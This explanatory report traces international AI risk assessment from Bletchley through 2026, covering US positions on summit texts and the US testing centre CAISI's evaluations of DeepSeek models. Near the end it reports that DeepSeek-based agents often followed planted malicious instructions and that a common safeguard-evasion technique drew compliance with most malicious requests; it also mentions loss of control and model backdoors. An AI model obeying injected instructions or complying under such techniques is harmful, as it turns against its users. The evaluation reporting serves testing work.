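# The United States and international AI risk assessment since 2025

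## How did governments assess AI risks together before 2025?

International AI risk assessment is the joint effort of governments and scientists to establish what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they could cause and how well the available safeguards work. It took shape in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Over the next fourteen months, governments backed a common scientific report, linked their new testing institutes in a network and agreed to create a scientific panel at the United Nations. The United States, under President Joe Biden, took part in all of these efforts, and China, its main rival in AI, joined some.

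After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States stopped supporting several of these efforts, though it kept testing AI models at home and opened talks with China on AI risks in 2026. The size of this change depends on what the country had previously committed to, which was in some respects less than it seems.

### Assessment, governance and the shared baseline

Assessing AI risks is different from governing them, although much writing on AI policy calls both governance. An assessment sets out what researchers know about a risk, including how capable the models are, how strong the evidence of harm is, and where experts disagree. Governance means the rules or duties a government adopts in response, such as a licence, a mandatory test or a ban. Two governments can accept the same assessment and still govern differently because they tolerate different levels of risk or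 want different things from the technology.

A shared baseline is a public account of AI's capabilities and risks that rival governments accept as a common starting point, even when they disagree on policy. For example, officials in Washington and Beijing might both accept that a model can help a novice correct mistakes in making a known toxin, and that a real attack would still take skills and equipment that few people have. Even if one government required developers to block requests for such help and the other left the matter to companies, they could negotiate without first having to persuade each other that the problem exists. A baseline can also leave factual questions open and explain what experts dispute and why.

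### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. They agreed that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (UK government, *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that amplify disinformation. They accepted that nobody fully understood what these models could do, which made the dangers hard to predict.

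The signatories then set an agenda with two items. The first was assessment. They would identify risks of shared concern, build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of them, and maintain it as capabilities grew. The second was governance, on which they promised much less. Each country would build its own policies, and they recognised that approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. The text committed neither the United States nor China to any particular rule, which probably helps to explain why both could sign it.

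*The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the hosts at Bletchley and at the follow-up summit in Seoul invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

On the second day at Bletchley, the countries present agreed to support a scientific report that would carry out the first item of their agenda. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) lists the United States and China among these countries. The United Kingdom commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who had won the Turing Award, the field's highest prize, to chair the work. His team was to summarise existing research on frontier AI without making policy recommendations. The result is the International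 AI Safety Report, which first appeared under a longer name and reached its second edition in 2026.

In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science for governments, as the report's inspiration. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but the AI report has no such step.

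Under the working rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair makes the final decision on the report's scope, authors and wording. The Chair appoints a group of writers and a group of senior advisers. An Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees, one from each country at Bletchley and one from the UN, comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each report. A secretariat inside the UK's AI Safety Institute collects the comments and coordinates the edits. The Chair and the secretariat seek consensus among the nominees, and the Chair decides if they cannot find it. Nominees see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but they cannot vote on the text or remove anything from it. Afterwards, they are to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the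 UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) was the first product, an interim report published in May 2024 that lists 75 contributing experts. The US nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, and China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Many of the writers also worked at US universities such as Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers. Bengio excluded company representatives from this first round to avoid conflicts of interest, but invited companies to send evidence for the next one.

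Only one nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, used the right to record a dissent. Seoighe objected that the tone was excessively negative and might leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. Seoighe also wanted more on human rights assessments before developers release a system. The lack of objections from Khan and Zeng is some evidence that neither government found the text intolerable, but it does not show that either government endorsed it.

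The arrangement protects the findings from diplomatic bargaining, because a government that dislikes a sentence can only object to it. But governments are also not committed to wording they never approved, and each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments behind it. An official in Washington or Beijing could therefore disregard the Report later without going back on anything their government had signed.

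### The US institute and the international network

Governments assessed AI risks by testing models as well as by reviewing the literature, and the United States and the United Kingdom took the lead in testing. During the Bletchley summit, the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) listed its tasks as evaluating the most advanced models, helping to develop standards for safety and testing, and working with similar institutes in "ally and partner nations", which did not include China.

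The institute did not regulate anyone and depended on companies' willingness to give it access. At first they were willing. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, told CSIS for *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests. The institute was also small. CSIS estimated that the more established institutes had around 20 to 30 staff each and typical budgets of about $10 million a year, while the UK's had about $65 million. The US institute also rested on one president's direction rather than on statute, so the next president could change its course without asking Congress. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies urged Congress to authorise it by law before the end of the year.

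The plan to connect the institutes came out of the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders of ten countries, including the United States under Biden, and the European Union affirmed that they would draw on assessments "such as the International AI Safety Report" to guide and align their policies where appropriate. This went further than anything at Bletchley because it covered using a common assessment as well as producing one. China was not a party to the statement. Chinese officials attended the ministers' talks in Seoul, but The Independent reported that China did not sign the ministers' statement, which dealt with thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks. The United States signed both statements. By mid-2024, both countries had supported the writing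 of a shared assessment, but only the United States had said it would let the result shape its policy.

Raimondo announced the network of institutes on the same occasion and was open about its political purpose. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, she said the point was to have the rules of the road for AI "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (IAPS, 2024), a think tank paper written before the meeting, treated whether to include China as an open question. The founding members left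 China out, although some scientists from governments outside the network attended the meeting.

The technical work was at an early stage. NIST's fact sheet on the launch, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, describes a first joint exercise in which experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and tendency to make up content when working from a given text. The exercise was mainly about method, and its most useful lesson was that small differences in how testers set up an evaluation can change the result. If two governments get different scores for the same model, they need to know whether the difference comes from the model or the procedure before they can agree on any fact about the model. The members also agreed to develop a shared scientific basis for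 risk assessments, which should be transparent and reproducible, among other things. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, including $3.8 million from the US foreign aid agency.

American motives were mixed, and Biden's officials saw no contradiction between sharing methods with allies and guarding an advantage over China. Raimondo told the meeting, as TIME reported, that advancing AI as quickly as possible without thinking of the consequences "isn't the smart thing to do". CSIS argued that leading the network served American interests, because the resulting testing practices would apply mostly to American companies and membership gave Washington a direct channel to the EU office writing the detailed rules for frontier developers. The fact sheet announcing the network also introduced a domestic taskforce, with members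 from the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, to test models for national security risks and keep adversaries from misusing American technology.

### The United Nations

Most of the UN's 193 member states had no nominee on the Report's panel and no institute in the network. They could take part through the General Assembly, which in March 2024 adopted by consensus a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The United States proposed it, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution was not binding, and it concerned governance more than assessment, since it created no body to examine evidence. The leaders at Seoul nevertheless credited it, in a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, with having "solidified the global understanding" that AI systems need safeguards. CSIS was less positive about such diplomatic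 initiatives, which in its view often lacked technical expertise that the institutes could supply.

AI risk assessment became part of the UN's plans in September 2024, when member states, including the United States and China, adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote at the Summit of the Future in New York. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, trace two later bodies to the compact: an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which every country would have a seat. The work is divided as it was at Bletchley, with the panel reporting on opportunities, risks and impacts and the dialogue discussing how to respond. Neither covers military AI. Bruun and colleagues see the panel as a response to a debate too easily steered by the states and corporations leading AI development.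 The panel had not yet been set up at the end of 2024, and the General Assembly did not appoint its members until February 2026.

### The first full edition

The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out on 29 January 2025. Ninety-six experts contributed to it, and 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated its advisory panel (Bengio, 2025). Khan and Zeng still held the American and Chinese seats. This time companies reviewed drafts; they included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft on the American side and Zhipu.ai on the Chinese side.

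The International AI Safety Report described some harms as well established, including scams, sexual imagery made without consent and biased outputs. For others, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and large-scale job losses, it found that evidence was gradually emerging. It also covered loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The report described a broad consensus that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this, but experts disagreed about the following years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention.

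Bengio and the other contributors left the choice of response to governments, but described why it was hard, calling the problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for better evidence and capabilities jump in the meantime, it may be unprepared or too late to prevent the harm. Two governments with the same facts could reasonably disagree about whether to act or wait.

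The Report had some gaps that goodwill between governments could not have closed. Much of the research on biological and chemical risks is classified, so a public report could not assess those risks fully, and governments with large secret programmes may know things that the Report's readers do not. The text also became dated quickly. Work on it ended on 5 December 2024, and before it was published OpenAI announced test results in which a new model, o3, beat all earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had advanced since the text was written.

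The UK government (2025) had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the Report's secretariat until they settled on a long-term international one, and Bengio was to stay on as Chair for 2025. The administration that had put Khan on the panel left office nine days before the Report was published.

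## What did the United States refuse to sign in Paris, and what has it signed since?

France and India organised the AI Action Summit, the first AI summit of Trump's second term, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Participants came from more than 100 countries. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the closing statement. The signatories included China and every member of the G7 group of rich democracies except the United States and the United Kingdom.

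The statement that the United States refused to sign in Paris contains very little about safety, although the refusal is often described as a rejection of an AI safety declaration. The United States has since joined several other international texts on AI, some of them with China. Comparing those texts with the Paris statement makes the US position easier to understand.

### What the Paris statement contained

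The AI Action Summit (2025) statement lists six priorities: widening access to AI; making it open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; encouraging innovation without concentrating the market; guiding AI's effects on work; making AI sustainable "for people and the planet"; and coordinating international governance. Founding members launched a platform for public-interest AI projects. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories on jobs.

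The Paris statement covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which roughly means false or manipulated content. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement. The statement doesn't mention cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or frontier models, and it contains no equivalent of Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm. It also omits the first full International AI Safety Report, which was published twelve days before the summit. "Safe" and "safety" occur six times, but two of these are in the sentence about earlier summits and two more are in lists of desirable qualities. The statement is better described as a declaration on access to AI and on AI's social and environmental effects.

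One sentence of the Paris statement concerns shared assessment. In it, the participants reaffirmed their commitment to start the Global Dialogue and the UN scientific panel. The United States had accepted that commitment less than five months earlier, when it adopted the Global Digital Compact, but did not repeat it in Paris because it did not sign. This was probably a larger break with its earlier position than not endorsing the safety paragraph, which contained almost no new requests.

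### What Vance argued

Vice President JD Vance spoke for the United States on 11 February. He opened by saying he was not there to talk about AI safety, according to *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, an approving commentary from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. His subject was "AI opportunity". His best-known line, quoted in the Washington Times (2025), was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said building power plants and chip factories would win it.

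According to the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025), Vance's first two policy points were that American AI should remain the world's "gold standard" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The Associated Press (2025) took the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Vance also said he did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window". Later accounts often drop this qualification, but Hodges (2025) quotes it with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

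Most of this is an argument about governance. A government could agree with Vance that early rules would do more harm than good and still accept every finding in the International AI Safety Report. The term "hand-wringing" goes a little beyond governance because it implies that people worry about AI more than the facts justify, but Vance did not support that with his own account of the risks.

Vance's speech also does little to explain why the United States refused to sign the statement. He attacked excessive regulation, but the signatories had promised dialogue and observatories and had agreed on no rules for AI developers. The statement's language on sustainability, inequality and international governance seems a more likely obstacle, and later negotiations give this reading some support.

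### Why Britain also declined

The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that neither the United States nor Britain signed the statement. The British government gave its own reasons, though reporting the two decisions together made it easy to conclude that Britain was following the United States. It said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security.

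Vance thought governments were too preoccupied with safety, whereas British officials had nearly the opposite complaint, that this text had too little about security. The text does not mention national security, which supports their objection. Britain was also still running the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. But the stated grounds may not fully explain Britain's refusal, because a year later it signed a declaration in New Delhi that was no stronger on national security, and this time the United States signed too.

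### The Delhi declaration

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The United States endorsed the summit's declaration and appears on the list of endorsers published by India's embassy in Belgrade, along with China, the United Kingdom, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The declaration initially had the support of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Three more endorsers had brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

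The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration commits its endorsers to very little. It has seven themes, including access to computing resources, skills, science and energy efficiency, and most come with a voluntary product such as a charter, playbook or online platform. The endorsers mainly "take note" of these products, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that they exist without endorsing their contents.

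The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The closest passage is about security. In it, the endorsers agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the importance of industry-led voluntary measures and suitable policy frameworks. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices, which could help people who test models but does not produce findings about them. The declaration does not mention the UN scientific panel or the Global Dialogue, both of which appear in the Paris statement, or the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which was published the same month as the declaration.

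MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, observed that the emphasis on industry-led measures matched positions the Trump administration had been advancing. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation and called in his speech for a firm rejection of global governance of AI. He objected that bureaucracies and centralised control would hinder adoption, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The same release promotes a programme for exporting American AI and a new Treasury fund at the World Bank to help countries adopt the technology. The administration was evidently willing to work through an international organisation when the purpose was to spread AI.

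The text changed more between Paris and Delhi than the American position did. India and many of the poorer countries that signed had their own reasons to put access and development first, so the change was not necessarily a concession to Washington.

### The G7 texts of 2026

The United States accepted considerably more in a declaration with its G7 allies. The group's digital ministers adopted it on 29 May 2026, ahead of the leaders' summit at Évian in France. They recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and they also mentioned design flaws and security weaknesses in AI systems. The declaration is closer to the Bletchley Declaration on these subjects than the Paris statement was.

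The ministers also planned to discuss how to make different frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare, though this does not oblige anyone to accept the results of an assessment. They wanted to include the OECD and members of the network of testing institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They praised the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative from 2023 through which companies voluntarily describe how they manage the risks of their models.

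According to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026), AI's energy impact was a key sticking point with the United States, and the ministers kept it in the final text only as a matter of energy consumption. This is some evidence that the environmental language in Paris had been a real obstacle for the United States.

The leaders were briefer when they met at Évian from 15 to 17 June. Their main passage on frontier AI is one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), a document otherwise about trade, energy and economic imbalances. In it, they ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and potential risks of AI, including in the financial sector, and ask the G7's cyber experts to share more information. They gave this work to existing groups and set no deadline.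 *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the leaders' texts do not mention the Hiroshima process.

In a separate Évian text, a call on protecting minors online, the G7 leaders supported "impartial evaluations" only for judging how AI affects "minors' safety". *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes this more broadly, as an agreement to impartial evaluations of AI models and common standards for assessing them. Such an agreement would have been a major step towards a shared baseline, but the leaders did not agree to evaluate models jointly for cyber or biological risks.

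President Emmanuel Macron said participants had agreed to work on a platform where democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). The leaders' paragraph on frontier AI is less ambitious and does not include this platform. Because the US president adopted that text, it is stronger evidence of what Washington accepted than Macron's account.

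At Évian the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). On 12 June, as Bitter recounts, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide. The scheme would matter for assessment as well as for business, because a government cannot itself test a model it cannot use.

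### The Pax Silica opportunity statement

A week after Évian, the State Department hosted a summit of Pax Silica, the initiative it had started in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and energy for AI. The United States and 34 other countries and regions, by the count of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, signed a statement there on 25 and 26 June.

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which the Japanese ministry published, is barely a page long. The United States and its 34 co-signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", cooperation on supply chains and more private investment. They want AI systems to be "secure and trusted", but they do not name any danger from these systems, set up any body or refer to any assessment. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state responsible for the initiative, told the summit that governments should approach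 AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction. Vance had made the same argument in Paris.

The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that Helberg described AI's danger as a practical matter of threats to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. He said the administration had therefore carefully managed the release of the most advanced models so that partners would not come under attack. Officials who talk this way accept that AI can be dangerous, but they list far fewer dangers than the International AI Safety Report does.

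The statement also places few demands on governments that regulate more heavily. The European Union joined Pax Silica itself at the same summit. It has since postponed some duties under its AI Act, the kind of law Vance had criticised, but has not abandoned the Act.

### The Carolina Principles and the G20

The United States held the 2026 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes China and Russia. On 1 September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that a White House official planned to press the other members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The next day, at a ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that every member had endorsed an American proposal called the Carolina Principles. A Bloomberg report in The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord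 with G20 members* (2026), called the endorsement a win for the administration and Silicon Valley.

The final wording is milder than the plan. In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to keep new regulation for problems that existing law cannot adequately address. The Principles do not rule out new regulators, so a government that wanted one for AI could argue that they allow it. The Star's report describes the document as a call to avoid creating new regulators, and TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) describes it as favouring rules for demonstrated harms over hypothetical risks. Neither instruction is in the text, which refers throughout to "emerging technologies" and does not mention AI.

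Still, the Principles lean clearly towards faster adoption. Ministers are to consider the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption, meaning the benefits people lose while they wait. The Principles mention risk management in supervised trials and a balance of risks and opportunities in setting standards, but none of them addresses the harm of deploying a technology too early. Members are to preserve "national sovereignty" over governance but remain free to join international discussions.

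The ministers' longer G20 statement does cover AI, mostly its use in public services, training, trade and supply chains. It comes closest to risk assessment when it encourages members to "advance measurement science for AI", the study of how to test AI systems. The evaluations it describes in detail are of government pilot projects, and they aim to find which uses bring the greatest benefits.

G20 leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami that the president's family owns. As of 5 December they had not adopted a text. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) cites local experts who said AI might be a major topic. Other reports suggest a thin agenda. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said Washington had hollowed out the G20's work and saw the summit mainly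 as a setting for talks with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. On 4 December, *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20* (Zachioti, 2026) reported that Trump had not invited the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. If the leaders adopt something on AI, it will probably stay close to what their ministers accepted in Chapel Hill.

### What Washington will and will not sign

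| Text | Did the US join? | Specific AI risks in the text | New bodies | Shared assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Information integrity | Public interest platform and observatories; support for two UN bodies | UN scientific panel |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | None | Voluntary platforms only | None |
| G7 digital ministers, May 2026 | Yes | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological misuse; harm to minors | None | Talks on comparable methods |
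| G7 leaders' growth statement, June 2026 | Yes | None in detail; finance and cybersecurity as areas to examine | None | None |
| AI opportunity statement, June 2026 | Yes | None | None | None |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | Yes | None | None | None |

This comparison rules out some simple explanations for the Paris refusal. The Trump administration is willing to name AI risks, since it accepted a G7 text on chemical and biological misuse that went further than anything in the Paris statement. It is also willing to sign alongside China and to accept international platforms if they are voluntary, as it did with several that came with the Delhi declaration.

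The Paris statement differs from the others in its support for UN institutions and coordinated governance, and in its language on sustainability and equality. It is unclear from the refusal alone which of these mattered more. Kratsios's speech in Delhi and the sovereignty clause in the Carolina Principles suggest that the institutions mattered more, while the G7 dispute over energy suggests that the language on sustainability and equality also mattered.

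On this record, the United States will sign a non-binding text that promotes adoption, leaves the rules to each country and assigns any work on risk to existing groups of officials. It is unlikely to sign one that backs a new international institution with a say over AI, and it has joined no text that calls for accepting the findings of an outside assessment. How much it will say about danger seems to depend on who else is signing. It named biological and chemical misuse with its G7 allies. The two texts it joined with China, from Delhi and Chapel Hill, name no specific AI risk, although both countries had named some at Bletchley.

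## What changed when the AI Safety Institute was renamed?

The United States kept testing AI models at home after it declined to sign in Paris. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST and still had no power over companies. Lutnick published a list of CAISI's tasks with the new name, and that list is a better guide to what changed than the name is.

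### What CAISI kept, lost and gained

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the core of the institute's work. CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Cybersecurity and biotechnology had also been the main concerns at Bletchley. CAISI would still help industry develop voluntary standards and would still work with defence and intelligence agencies, which the institute had begun doing in 2024.

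The institute's founding tasks in 2023 included working with similar institutes in allied countries, but Lutnick's list does not. The list also omits loss of control and AI-generated content, although the latter had been a research priority for the international network the previous November. The word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. The phrase "such as" allowed CAISI to study other dangers, but the word "demonstrable" set a condition that loss of control could hardly have met in mid-2025, when experts still disagreed about whether it was plausible.

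Most of the new tasks concern rivalry with other countries. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of "adversary" countries, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors and covert foreign influence in adversaries' models. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released in July, directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Lutnick also gave CAISI the diplomatic job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and securing American dominance of international AI standards.

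CAISI's diplomatic role makes its findings harder to use as part of a shared baseline, because a body that both measures risks and argues against foreign rules has a stake in the results. Officials abroad therefore have a reason to give its findings less weight than they would if they fully trusted it, though its tests may still be sound.

Observers interpreted the change in opposite ways. Paulo Carvao, in an opinion piece republished by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness (Carvao, 2025). A comment in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the change as the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The tests for dangerous capabilities survived almost intact, which fits the view that the mission continued, but the purpose Lutnick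 gave them fits Carvao's interpretation.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

In September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models, which were made by DeepSeek. In November it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. CAISI (2026) also compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models in an evaluation published on 1 May.

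DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it, so CAISI could test it on cloud computers of its choosing. CAISI compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, from five fields. The figures below are the percentages of tasks each model solved, except in the last row.

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
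|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | No score | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
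| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall capability score | All five | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from exam design called Item Response Theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

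pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it, and the chance rises the further its capability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI chose the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the scores, giving each of the five fields equal weight. On its published scale, each additional 200 points of capability triples a model's odds of solving a given task. Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 199 points, so its odds are about three times as high. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

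CAISI then plotted 35 American and Chinese models on this capability scale, drew a trend line through the best from each country, and found that the Chinese line ran about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller gap, because they put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

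The disagreement comes largely from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's model beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine and trails it by one point on GPQA-Diamond and five on SWE-Bench Verified. On the other three it trails by 14 to 17 points. CAISI built two of these, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, and the tasks in PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public. The scores can't show why the results differ between benchmarks. DeepSeek may have reported the tests on which its model did well, or the model may have seen material resembling public tests during training. It may also just be better at mathematics than at long practical tasks.

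CAISI took several precautions against an unfair result. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends, reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that the model was running properly, and committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where it could compare costs. Seven months earlier, CAISI had reported that a comparable American model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best. A tester that only wanted to promote American products would probably have left out the newer finding.

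The evaluation also has weaknesses. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks and acknowledged that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and computing budgets. Results from the network's first joint exercise in 2024 were also sensitive to small differences in set-up.

### Could Beijing accept the result?

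Chinese officials could already accept part of CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's model. CAISI, a US government tester, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, agree on the GPQA-Diamond result. Chinese researchers can also download the model and repeat CAISI's other tests if the tasks are public.

Outside researchers cannot check PortBench because CAISI keeps its tasks secret, and much of the gap that CAISI found depends on benchmarks of this kind. CAISI has good reason for the secrecy, since developers could otherwise train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident. But it also means the Chinese government must trust a rival's account of questions that no Chinese expert may have seen. An outside body trusted by both countries could hold the tasks, but neither country has appointed one for CAISI's evaluations.

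Results from other governments would also help. Britain's institute found in 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the most advanced closed models by four to seven months on cyber capabilities, according to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. CAISI's eight-month figure is a different measure, so the two cannot be used to check each other. If both institutes ran the same test on the same models, a matching result would be harder to dismiss as American advocacy.

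The first DeepSeek evaluation would be harder for Beijing to accept. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and tested more than capability. NIST reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Chinese engineers could check such claims and have their own reasons to fix the weaknesses.

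But the evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Beijing could not accept that figure without conceding that its own positions were false. Lutnick then presented the whole evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This gives Chinese readers a reason to discount the security measurements too, even though those matter most for everyone's safety.

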